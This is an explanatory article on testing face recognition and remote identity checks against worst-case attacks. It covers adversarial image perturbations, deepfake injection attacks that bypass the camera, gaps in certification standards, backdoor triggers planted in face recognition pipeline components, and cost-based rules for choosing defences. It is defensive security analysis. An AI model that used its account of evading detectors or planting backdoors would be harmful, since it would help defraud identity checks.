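The winner defended against gradient attacks by blurring each photo before recognition. Blurring disrupts fine patterns, but the organisers had made their patterns without accounting for it. An attacker who knew about the blur could include it when calculating the gradient, as Tramèr and colleagues recommend for any processing step, so the 6.1% figure could rise considerably under an adaptive attack.

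### Whether real attackers resemble the formula

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that research on tiny pixel changes described an attacker few real systems face. Carlini and colleagues agree that this threat model is highly limited. Someone who submits a photo to an automatic system does not need to keep the changes invisible, and may not know which network the system uses. Apruzzese and colleagues made a related objection in the title of their 2022 paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". The success of black grids in the 2025 challenge gives their objection some support.

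A practical advantage of the formula is that it stays the same when attacks improve. Croce and Hein could correct old scores because the designers had stated how much change to an image their classifiers were meant to withstand. If the designers had claimed only to resist a particular attack, their scores might have remained accurate but become irrelevant once stronger attacks appeared.

With a fixed definition of robust accuracy, researchers can also use attacks to find an upper bound and mathematical proofs to find a lower one. For one digit classifier in the AutoAttack tests, the designers had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the attack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. No future attack within the same limit can therefore lower that score by more than 0.64 percentage points on those test images. For larger changes to photographs, the robust accuracy that researchers could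 prove in 2020 was much lower than what adversarial training appeared to achieve.

Worst-case tests can be useful even if nobody attacks the system. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but a deliberate search might find one quickly.

They also argue that a system vulnerable to tiny pixel changes will almost certainly be vulnerable to more realistic attacks. This is plausible if the realistic attacker knows as much and can make larger changes, but less convincing if the attacker knows less. In the FaceSec tests, stickers always defeated FaceNet when the attacker had full knowledge but succeeded only 1% of the time when the attacker had none.

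A better score on the formula also does not always mean better protection. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, the classifier trained with a limit of 16 was much stronger against the pixel changes it had trained on than the one trained with a limit of 4. But the second classifier did better on average against the other six kinds of change and made fewer mistakes on ordinary images, so an operator more worried about unfamiliar attacks would have reason to choose it.

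## Remote identity checks and attacks outside the scope of the test

People complete remote identity checks on their own phone or computer, so a test of these checks can include very strong attacks and still miss the methods real attackers use. The main biometric testing standard covers masks, photos and videos held up to a camera, but an attacker who controls the device may not need to show the camera anything.

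### Checking a selfie against a document

A person who opens a bank account online often has to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie or a short video. Software checks that the document is genuine, that a live person is in front of the camera, and that the person's face matches the portrait on the document. The FIDO Alliance certifies software for the face check, with separate tests for portraits taken from a photo of the document and portraits transferred digitally from the document itself, for example from a passport's chip. Some services are fully automatic, while in others a human operator reviews doubtful cases or every case, or interviews the applicant on a video call.

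An applicant can attack this process by holding a fake up to the camera or submitting a forged document. An attacker can also replace the selfie after the camera captures it and before the software extracts features from it. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a specification from the European standards body CEN, defines this as an injection attack. The false sample might be an old recording of the victim or a deepfake, a video that AI software has generated or altered to show the victim's face.

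An ISO framework shows nine points of attack on a biometric system. The first is the sensor, and the second is the data leaving it. A border authority owns its cameras and the connections behind them, so an attacker would have to tamper with official equipment to reach the second point. In a remote check, the applicant owns the camera, and the service receives only the data that the applicant's device sends.

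### What a test at the camera leaves out

The testing standard behind the phone schemes, ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), covers only the first of the nine points. A product can therefore stop the best masks in the laboratory and earn a certificate without being tested against injected video. FIDO's tests have included deepfakes since 2023, but only as presentation attacks, so they can exclude a video that an attacker injects even if they cover the same video played to the camera.

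Related standards have a similar gap. ISO/IEC 19792, a general standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, doesn't cover requirements for databases or communication channels (ISO, 2025). The ISO/IEC 19989 series, which adapts the Common Criteria to biometrics, mostly leaves the replacement of samples to general IT security evaluations. This division is reasonable because protecting data in transit is a familiar problem in computer security. But it fails if an operator buys a product with only the biometric certificate and assumes that someone has tested the rest.

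The certificate does give the operator useful information. It shows that the laboratory's fakes, presented to the camera, succeeded no more often than the scheme allows. It gives no success rate for injected data. In symbols, let *S* be the set of attacks within the scope of the test, *A* the set of all attacks open to a real attacker, and *s*(*a*) the success rate of attack *a*. Then

$$\max_{a \in S} s(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a)$$

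The left side is the worst case that a perfect test could find within *S*, and the right side is the worst case that the operator faces. The right side can be 100% even if the left side is zero. Better masks or more volunteers make the estimate of the left side more accurate, but the operator learns nothing more about attacks outside *S*.

Detectors for fakes shown to the camera still give some protection against injected media. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), an attacker who injects forged media must also get it past the same detector, though this does not protect the system in every case. A detector trained to notice the edge of a mask or the glare of a screen may find neither in an injected video.

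Good protection at the camera can also change what attackers do. Kévin Carta, the director of a French test laboratory, said in 2024 that the best detectors easily recognise a screen and that this gives attackers a motive to bypass the camera (Biometric Update, *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*). If fraudsters make 1,000 attempts with fakes at the camera and 2% succeed, there are 20 frauds. If half of those attempts were instead injection attacks with a 30% success rate, the total would rise to 10 + 150 = 160, although the product's measured rate for fakes at the camera would still be 2%.

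Injection attacks are also easier to repeat than presentation attacks. In Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*, experts from the European Association for Biometrics describe presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale. An attacker who can inject data into a system can do so many times, so even an attack that rarely works can be worthwhile when tried on many accounts.

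### Official warnings and an industry forecast

Public bodies have warned about injection attacks without saying how many occur. NIST states that all types of remote identity check, including video calls with a trained operator, are "in some way vulnerable" to injected and forged media. According to CEN, the EU's cybersecurity agency and agencies in France, Germany and Spain have identified such attacks as feasible. These warnings are good evidence that the attacks are possible, but they don't help anyone running these checks estimate how many to expect.

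The available forecast, from a 2026 market report by Biometric Update and the research firm Goode Intelligence, is for more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028. The report's publishers have an interest in the market for defences, and its readers include companies shopping for them. The figure also includes failed attacks, and one automated campaign could add millions of those, so the total is a poor guide to losses.

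Tests by the US Department of Homeland Security may provide better evidence of how well products resist these attacks. *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that the department was extending its tests of remote identity checks to deepfakes and AI-generated documents. A government test can compare products without relying on their makers' figures, but it can't show how often criminals attack those products.

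### How the new rules choose attacks

The rules that now address injection attacks differ in who chooses the attacks and in whether anybody has to carry them out.

CEN/TS 18099 was the only formal specification in use for testing resistance to injection attacks as of July 2026, according to Biometric Update. CEN approved it in October 2024 for an initial three years and planned to ask its members after two years whether it should become a full European Standard. Like the Common Criteria, it rates attacks by the effort they take. It adds two factors to the usual five: how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data, and how closely anyone watches the session.

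European rules are making these tests compulsory for some companies. ETSI EN 119 461, a European standard for identity checks, requires injection tests and documented evidence of the results. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers need tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and face matcher accuracy by the end of 2026. These providers are companies whose electronic signatures and similar services have a special legal status in the EU.

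An international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, is following the European one. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), its first working draft, lets the evaluator choose the attacks but sets minimum numbers. At the lowest of its three levels, nobody has to inject anything, and the developer can assess its own product. The two higher levels require these tests:

| | Substantial | High |
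|---|---|---|
| Kinds of false sample | at least 10 | at least 15 |
| Ways of injecting them | at least 2 | at least 3 |
| Time for the whole evaluation | 25 person-days | at least 30 person-days |
| Attacks the product must resist | rated up to 39 points | also those rated 40 or more, unless "not practical" |

The developer may write the document that lists the threats to test. To reduce the risk that this list favors the developer, the evaluator has to approve it and also try attacks that are not on it.

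A product fails if an attack within its level works once and the evaluator can repeat it. This is much stricter than FIDO's rule for phones, which allows a few successes with each kind of fake. The draft also recommends that the product wrongly reject no more than 15% of genuine attempts, measured over at least 300 attempts. Without such a limit, a product could pass by rejecting nearly everyone.

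As under the Common Criteria, an attack rated above the product's level doesn't count, even if it works. Suppose an attack on a product tested at the Substantial level scores 38 points when nobody watches the session, so the product fails. If a trained operator briefly watches each session from a distance, the draft adds two points for discovering the attack and three for repeating it. The total is then 43, and the product passes with the same software and weakness. The extra points make sense if the operator makes the attack harder, but the result doesn't apply to a buyer who runs the product without an operator. The developer can keep the report private, so the buyer may not find out about the weakness.

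If the evaluator can't find a way to inject data within the time limit, they don't have to make any false samples, so the product can pass without a test of whether it recognises deepfakes. This saves work, but if somebody later finds a way to inject data, the operator has no test result for the remaining defences.

ISO still listed ISO/IEC 25456 as a working draft in mid-2026, so its numbers may change. *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article by the test laboratory iBeta in Biometric Update, mentions plans to publish the standard in 2027. A separate ISO project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, will cover tests of deepfake detectors and is at an even earlier stage.

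FIDO's requirement for remote face checks is weaker. The manufacturer must document how its product guards against injected and replayed data, and the laboratory checks the document. Nobody has to attempt an injection, so a certified product may have faced more than 2,000 presentation attacks but no injection attacks. FIDO says future versions may include penetration tests, in which the laboratory would try to break in. In August 2026, FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification Resource Documentation* still listed the January 2025 version as active.

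Both FIDO and the ISO draft discuss defending against attacks by asking the applicant for something unpredictable, such as a series of head movements in random order. If there are two possible orders and the attacker has prepared a video of one, the video has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of matching at least one of five tries. With five different movements there are 120 possible orders, and the chance falls to about 4%. These figures assume that the service picks a new order for each try. The defence doesn't stop a deepfake that responds live, although the ISO draft says that live fakes usually contain many visible defects. Those defects may become harder to see as the software improves.

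NIST published its guidelines in July 2025, for services that check people's identity online. It sets numerical limits for most of the errors in a remote check:

| Error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Matching the wrong person's face | 1 in 10,000 |
| Accepting a presentation attack | under 7% |
| Accepting a forged document, in automated checks | 10% |
| Accepting injected or forged media | none set |

The services must use technical controls to gain confidence that images come from a real camera, and must examine all images and videos for signs of forgery. They must test the software that does this against "available attack artifacts", meaning forged images and videos they can obtain. This is closest to testing with known attacks, but services don't have to find the strongest ones, so a service could test only old, crude deepfakes and truthfully report a low error rate.

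NIST requires the service to record which kinds of forgery it used in the test and how many the software missed, and to share these records on request with organisations that rely on the service. An operator can therefore see how demanding the test was, as well as whether the service passed. The forged-document limit matters because even a strict face matcher can't detect a fraudster whose own portrait is on a forged document, since the fraudster is a live person with a matching face. Under the weakest-link rule used in effort ratings, improving the matcher would not make this attack any harder.

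NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* leaves attacks on a service's infrastructure, including insider threats, to other guidance. CEN excludes presentation attacks and the evaluation of cryptographic protections. An operator who wants to cover the whole process therefore needs several tests and someone to check for gaps between them.

### Hidden triggers in 20 face recognition pipelines

Even a test of every route into a system could miss a weakness that somebody planted while building it. *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model learns in training. A particular visual pattern, called the trigger, later activates the behaviour. Face recognition developers often get training data or finished models from other companies, which gives an attacker a chance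 to plant a backdoor.

The researchers built 20 pipelines by combining two face detectors, two liveness detectors and five matching models. The face detector locates the face and features such as the eyes, the liveness detector checks for presentation attacks, and the matching model turns the face into numbers for comparison. They tried 15 attack cases, almost all of them backdoors in a single component. The attack is useful only if an insider first enrols while displaying the trigger. Anyone else who displays it may then pass as the insider.

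A trigger has to get through every stage to work. Le Roux and colleagues therefore measured its success by multiplying three rates:

$$\text{Success} = P(\text{face detected}) \times P(\text{accepted as live}) \times P(\text{match})$$

The table gives averages over the pipelines for six of the cases.

| Component with the backdoor | Trigger | Detected | Accepted as live | Matched | Whole system |
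|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face detector | across the whole face | 98.9% | 76.7% | 98.6% | 74.8% |
| Matching model | across the whole face | 96.3% | 76.1% | 87.4% | 64.1% |
| Liveness detector | across the whole face | 96.3% | 94.1% | 67.3% | 61.0% |
| Liveness detector | glasses | 97.5% | 77.4% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Matching model | small patch | 99.2% | 20.3% | 97.6% | 19.7% |
| Face detector | small patch | 99.9% | 20.4% | 95.3% | 19.4% |

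A backdoor in the face detector was the most successful option in 16 of the 20 pipelines, even though the matching model seems the more obvious target because it makes the comparison. A tester who had checked only the matching model for backdoors would have missed the best target in those 16.

Testing one component alone can also exaggerate the danger. With the small patch, the compromised matching model matched 97.6% of the pairs that reached it, but the liveness detector had already stopped about four-fifths of the faces. Conversely, one compromised matching model performed normally by itself but matched every pair of faces once it was part of a pipeline. The researchers suspect the way the pipeline cropped and aligned faces triggered the backdoor each time.

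The high figures in the first three rows are not estimates of how often attacks would succeed on real systems. Le Roux and colleagues say that patterns covering the whole face are hardly practical in real life. In a physical test with ten people and a small trigger, up to 70% of attacks succeeded, but only about 20% succeeded when the two images were taken on different days. Even without a trigger or a backdoor, the pipelines matched about 5% of pairs of different people, 500 times the rate that NIST allows. Backdoors intended to work without an insider succeeded less than 10% of the time.

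Ordinary certification tests would probably not find such a backdoor, because most of the compromised models performed about as well as clean ones until someone displayed the trigger, and a laboratory wouldn't know what to display. During training, however, the researchers found that matching models learned the tampered identities unusually quickly, and removing the fastest-learned identities eliminated the backdoor in all five models they tried. An operator who buys a finished product can't apply this defence and has to find out from the supplier who trained each component and on what data.

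## What it costs to prepare for the worst case

An operator has a limited budget for defences against masks, injected videos, forged documents and hidden backdoors. A defence that stops one may do little against another, and most defences also turn away some genuine users. Even after measuring the worst case perfectly, the operator must still decide how to weigh a rare but severe weakness against a common but milder one.

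### Three rules for choosing a defence

Write *L*(*d*, *a*) for the loss from attack *a* under defence *d*. The loss could be an amount of money, but the share of attacks that succeed is simpler. An operator who wants to minimise the greatest loss finds the worst attack on each defence and picks the defence whose worst attack does the least damage:

$$\min_d \; \max_a \; L(d, a)$$

This rule, associated with the statistician Abraham Wald, requires no information about how often attackers use each method. An operator who wants to minimise the expected loss does need that information. If π is the share of attacks of each kind, as in the Cagliari group's comparison of fusion rules, the choice is

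$$\min_d \; \sum_a \pi_a \, L(d, a)$$

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimising the greatest regret. Regret is the extra loss an operator suffers by not having the best available defence against the attack that comes:

$$\min_d \; \max_a \; \big[\, L(d, a) - \min_{d'} L(d', a) \,\big]$$

An attack that every defence handles equally badly causes no regret, because no other choice would have helped.

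Suppose an operator can deploy only one of two defences. The table shows how often each attack would succeed and the regret it would cause, in percentage points.

| Attack | Success, Defence 1 | Success, Defence 2 | Regret, Defence 1 | Regret, Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 10% | 60% | 0 | 50 |
| Printed photos | 20% | 2% | 18 | 0 |
| Video replays | 25% | 2% | 23 | 0 |
| **Greatest** | **25%** | **60%** | **23** | **50** |

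Defence 1 has both the smaller greatest loss and the smaller greatest regret. But if masks make up 2% of attacks and the other two methods 49% each, the expected success rates are

$$\text{Defence 1: } 0.02 \times 10 + 0.49 \times 20 + 0.49 \times 25 \approx 22\%$$

$$\text{Defence 2: } 0.02 \times 60 + 0.49 \times 2 + 0.49 \times 2 \approx 3\%$$

The operator who guards against the worst case would therefore let through about 190 more attacks in every 1,000. If masks make up a share *m* of attacks and the rest are still evenly split, the two defences let through the same number of attacks when 22.5 − 12.5*m* = 2 + 58*m*, or *m* ≈ 29%. To choose between them, the operator only needs to know whether the share of masks is likely to exceed that figure.

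The rules for loss and regret can also favour different defences. If Defence 2 let through 30% of masks instead of 60%, Defence 1's greatest loss would still be smaller, at 25%. But Defence 2's greatest regret would fall to 20 points, below the 23 points for Defence 1.

All these figures assume that every successful attack is equally harmful. A fraudster who pays for a custom mask probably has a valuable target in mind. When masks make up 2% of attacks, Defence 1 is the better choice if a successful mask attack costs the operator more than about 20 times as much as a successful print or replay attack.

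A designer who looks only at the strongest attack can make a different mistake. Suppose masks are the strongest attack on the existing system, so the designer compares the two defences on masks alone. Masks succeed 10% of the time against Defence 1 and 60% of the time against Defence 2. Reporting 10% as the new worst case for Defence 1 would be wrong, because replays succeed against it 25% of the time. Even a perfect mask detector would leave the worst case at 25%. Halving the success rate of replays would lower the worst case only to 20%, the success rate of printed photos.

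### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) argued against imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. People who reason this way consider what might go wrong but not what it costs to prevent it. They also expect their opponents to prove that the disaster is impossible, which is rarely feasible. The same reasoning can support opposite policies. A bank could demand a stricter face check because a thief might empty someone's account, or a looser one because a stranded customer might urgently need money. Schneier also objected that worst-case thinking puts what people can imagine ahead of what they know.

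Schneier was writing mostly about terrorism and public policy, and these objections apply better to decisions than to tests. A laboratory that finds that masks succeed 60% of the time has measured a real weakness, but it would be a mistake to spend the budget as if every attacker had a mask.

The economic version of the argument is more precise. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, a paper that also appeared in Schneier's collection *Economics of Information Security and Privacy III* (2013), asked why so few internet users come to harm. In one survey, 90% of users reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users whose accounts are hijacked each year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley's answer is that an attack on a large population must pay on average. In slightly simplified notation, an attack on *N* people is profitable only if

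$$(1 - q) \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \, G_i \; > \; C(N)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the attack works on a given person, *G* is what the attacker gains from that person, *q* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud afterwards, and *C*(*N*) is the total cost. A few defenceless people aren't enough to make the attack worthwhile if the attacker can't tell in advance who they are.

Their main example is a person who uses a dog's name as the password for a bank account holding $100. Suppose 1% of people do this, and an automatic search can find the dog's name for 1% and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account per million people, for an average gain of a hundredth of a cent per person. If 100 attackers try the same trick, they all reach the same account and have to share the $100. The attack therefore probably costs more than it earns, even though the password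 is weak.

An attack can also go unused because an easier one is available. Researchers found a way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European payment card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards that had no such protection.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, uses the attacker's costs to decide which attacks a defender can neglect. In a scalable attack, such as spam, doubling the number of victims adds very little to the cost, so everyone needs protection. In a non-scalable attack, the cost grows in proportion to the number of victims, so the attacker has to choose them well. A custom mask is non-scalable because the attacker needs a new one for each victim, while an automated injection attack can be scalable.

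Good targets are hard to identify when they are rare. Suppose one account in 10,000 is worth the price of a mask, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to pay off. Herley's formula divides 1/20 by 1/10,000, so the attacker needs a clue 500 times as common among the good targets as among everyone else. A postcode or a job title is unlikely to be that informative.

### Attackers who change method

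The main objection to relying on past frequencies is that they partly reflect the defences in place at the time. When one method stops working, attackers may try another, as spammers did when they moved their text into images. The 2% share for masks might come from a period when replays worked so well that attackers didn't need masks.

The economic argument supports both this objection and the case against worst-case thinking. If criminals ignored the PIN attack because other cards were easier to exploit, removing those cards would make the attack more attractive. Florêncio and Herley note that attackers repeat and copy whatever makes a profit.

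Whether attackers switch depends on what it costs them. Suppose a successful fraud earns $500, a replay costs $1 per try and a mask costs $400. These are the average profits per try:

| Method | Under Defence 1 | Under Defence 2 | Under Defence 2, if masks cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | $124 | $9 | $9 |
| Mask | −$350 | −$100 | $200 |

At $400 a mask, attackers lose money on masks under either defence, so Defence 2 is the better choice even though 60% of masks would get through. If the price falls below $291, attackers earn more per try from a mask than from a replay under Defence 2. They might still prefer replays if they could send hundreds in the time it takes to make one mask. A forecast therefore has to include both the speed and the price of each method.

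There is some evidence that attackers act on public knowledge of a weakness, though publishing one doesn't always lead to more attacks. In Schneier's collection, Ransbotham and Mitra examined security alerts from 960 clients of a US security company. When someone published a software flaw immediately, instead of first giving the software's maker time to fix it, attacks began to spread sooner and reached slightly more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks was slightly lower. These findings may not apply to attacks that use masks, because copying an attack on software is much easier than making a mask.

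Expected loss is the better guide for mass fraud when attackers find it hard to switch methods. A bank with millions of ordinary customers would waste money by choosing Defence 1 to stop a few mask attacks while replay attacks emptied accounts every day. If attackers can switch easily, they will soon concentrate on the weakest point, and the highest success rate of any attack becomes a better forecast than last year's average.

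The worst case also matters more when an attacker wants one particular victim. Florêncio and Herley exclude such attackers from their model, along with people who act out of revenge or curiosity. Herley accepts that a defender can't ignore any attack if the possible gain is unlimited or the attack costs nothing. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, he argues that targeting individuals is profitable only if a few people have very valuable accounts and the attacker can see who they are. A celebrity or a company's finance director may be such a target. A bank could therefore use Defence 2 for most customers and require an extra check for customers like these.

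### What genuine users pay

As with phone unlocking, stopping more fakes often means refusing more genuine users. The US Department of Homeland Security tested six active liveness systems, which ask people to do something such as move their head, and 15 passive systems, which only examine images. The department wanted fewer than 3% of genuine attempts to fail. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that none of the active systems met that target, with failure rates from 3.5% to 58.6%. The checks took 22 to 40 seconds on average.

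A newer round of tests in 2026 shows that strong protection doesn't have to be slow. An active system from Identy.io stopped every attack. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, it was the fastest of the six active systems, at about 18 seconds, and 96.3% of users were satisfied. But it refused about 6% of genuine attempts, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports, while a passive system from Paravision refused less than 0.5% and let through 1.7% of attacks.

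Suppose a service receives a million genuine attempts and 1,000 attacks like those in the test. Identy's system would stop about 17 attacks that Paravision's would miss, but it would refuse at least 55,000 more genuine attempts, or more than 3,200 for each extra attack stopped. Identy's system is the better choice only if an attack that gets through does more than 3,200 times as much harm as a refused genuine attempt. That is possible for large bank transfers if a refused customer can try again, but unlikely for a service that protects little of value. As with morph detectors, the better choice depends heavily on how rare attacks are.

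These are different products, so the comparison doesn't show how many more people either system would refuse if its maker made it stricter. Eight of the 12 passive systems in the 2026 tests met the limit on refusing genuine users, but only one met the limit on accepting attacks. Their makers seem to have found it easier to accept genuine users than to stop attackers.

Errors can also affect some groups more than others. In the earlier tests, active systems wrongly refused 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and over, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*. The department found no consistent gaps by gender, race or skin tone. However, *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) cites studies that found significantly higher error rates for darker-skinned people, and attributes them to too few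 examples in training and to darker skin reflecting less light.

Such gaps may not be inevitable. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* describes a test with 148 volunteers from different groups in which the system accepted every genuine submission as live. But a test this small could have missed a moderate gap. If one group had 30 volunteers who each submitted one image, and the true refusal rate for that group was 9%, the test would still show no refusals for them about one time in 17.

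None of these tests measured how the gap changes when the same system becomes stricter. Raising the threshold could widen the gap, because the system would newly reject more genuine users from a group whose scores already lie close to the threshold.

### Dim rooms and loosened settings

Laboratory figures may understate how many genuine users a system will refuse. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive systems on photos of 634 volunteers, taken with three phones in three conditions. The makers had set their systems to refuse about 1% of genuine users, and the team counted how many systems refused less than 3% on every phone.

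| Condition | Systems that met the limit | Predicted refusals by a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, with staff guiding the user | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Automatic capture, with no staff | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Dim light, with staff guiding the user | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system refused nobody in office lighting, but it refused 66% of people who used an iPhone 14 in dim light. People who verify their identity at home may well do so in the evening, so dim light is a realistic condition.

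Howard and colleagues warn that too many refusals could weaken security. Nearly all attempts come from genuine users, so an operator hears many more complaints about refusals than about missed attacks and may loosen the settings. The looser settings would let more fakes through, even in good light. This is a prediction, because the team tested only genuine users. However, the minimum rule for combining face and fingerprint scores failed in a similar way once its designer had to keep refusals low.

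### The price of testing and neglected attacks

Testing under realistic conditions is expensive. Howard and colleagues note that tests with live volunteers cost more than tests on stored images and are harder to repeat. FIDO's phone test already requires 2,100 attack transactions. Running it on three phones in three lighting conditions would require 18,900, and each new species of fake would add another 1,350. A small company may be unable to afford this, and a large one could spend the money on fixing known weaknesses instead.

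Money spent on defending against a rare attack can't be spent on common ones. In the two-defence example, suppose the operator has bought Defence 1 and can afford one improvement. If masks make up 2% of attacks, a perfect mask detector would stop two additional attacks in every 1,000, while halving the success rate of replays would stop about 61. Minimising the greatest loss and minimising expected loss both favour the replay improvement here, because replays are the strongest remaining attack and are also common. An operator who still thought of masks as the worst case would buy the less effective mask detector.

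Herley objects more broadly to models in which a defender must block every attack. If one remaining weakness made all other protection worthless, partial improvements would have no value, and the defender would have no basis for deciding what to fix first. Researchers who criticised the focus on tiny pixel changes in attacks on image classifiers were similarly concerned that effort was going to unlikely attacks.

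### Ranges, layers and repeated tests

An operator who can't estimate the exact share of each attack may still be able to give a range. If masks make up between 0% and 10% of attacks, and prints and replays split the rest evenly, the expected attack success rate is between 2% and 7.8% under Defence 2 and between 21.3% and 22.5% under Defence 1. Defence 2 is better throughout the range, so the operator can choose between them without knowing the exact share of masks.

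With a wider range of possible attack mixes, the choice of defence can depend on what the operator wants to limit. If masks could make up as much as half of all attacks, the expected attack success rate could reach 31% under Defence 2 but no more than 22.5% under Defence 1. An operator who wants to limit the greatest expected loss would therefore choose Defence 1, while one who wants to limit regret would choose Defence 2, whose greatest regret is about 15 points, compared with 20.5 for Defence 1. When the two criteria favour different defences, it may be worth paying for better information about attackers before buying either.

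If the operator uses both defences, an attacker has to get past each of them. If the two err independently, masks succeed 6% of the time (10% × 60%), prints 0.4% and replays 0.5%. If they tend to miss the same fakes, the rates could be as high as 10%, 2% and 2%, but no higher, because an attack can't pass both checks more often than it passes the harder one. Even then, the combination stops every type of attack at least as often as either defence alone. The drawback is again that some genuine users are refused. If each defence refuses 3% of genuine attempts, the two together refuse between 3% and 6%.

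Another layer of defence can catch fraud after the attacker has logged in. Florêncio and Herley suggest that a bank may get more from detecting suspicious transfers than from any other investment, because this protects customers however the attacker got in. If monitoring stopped 80% of frauds after login, successful fraud with masks under Defence 2 would fall from 60% to 12% of attempts. This works because banks can often reverse transfers. It doesn't help a border post after a traveller has left the airport, or a phone owner after a thief has read their messages.

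Operators can also choose a defence for current conditions and test it again when they change, for instance when masks become cheaper or someone publishes a new attack method. This is safest when the defence can be replaced quickly. A bank can update its software in days, but a passport issued with a morphed photo may stay valid for ten years, so passport offices have more reason to prepare for attacks that are still rare.

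Changes in attackers' methods are hard to detect because an operator mainly sees the attacks that fail. Under Defence 2, the system catches 98% of prints and replays but only 40% of masks. Defence 1 becomes the better choice when masks reach 29% of all attacks, but at that point they will make up only about 14% of the attacks the system catches. An operator who waited for masks to reach 29% of caught attacks would switch far too late. Customers' reports of fraud can help correct the count if investigators can work out how the attacker got in.
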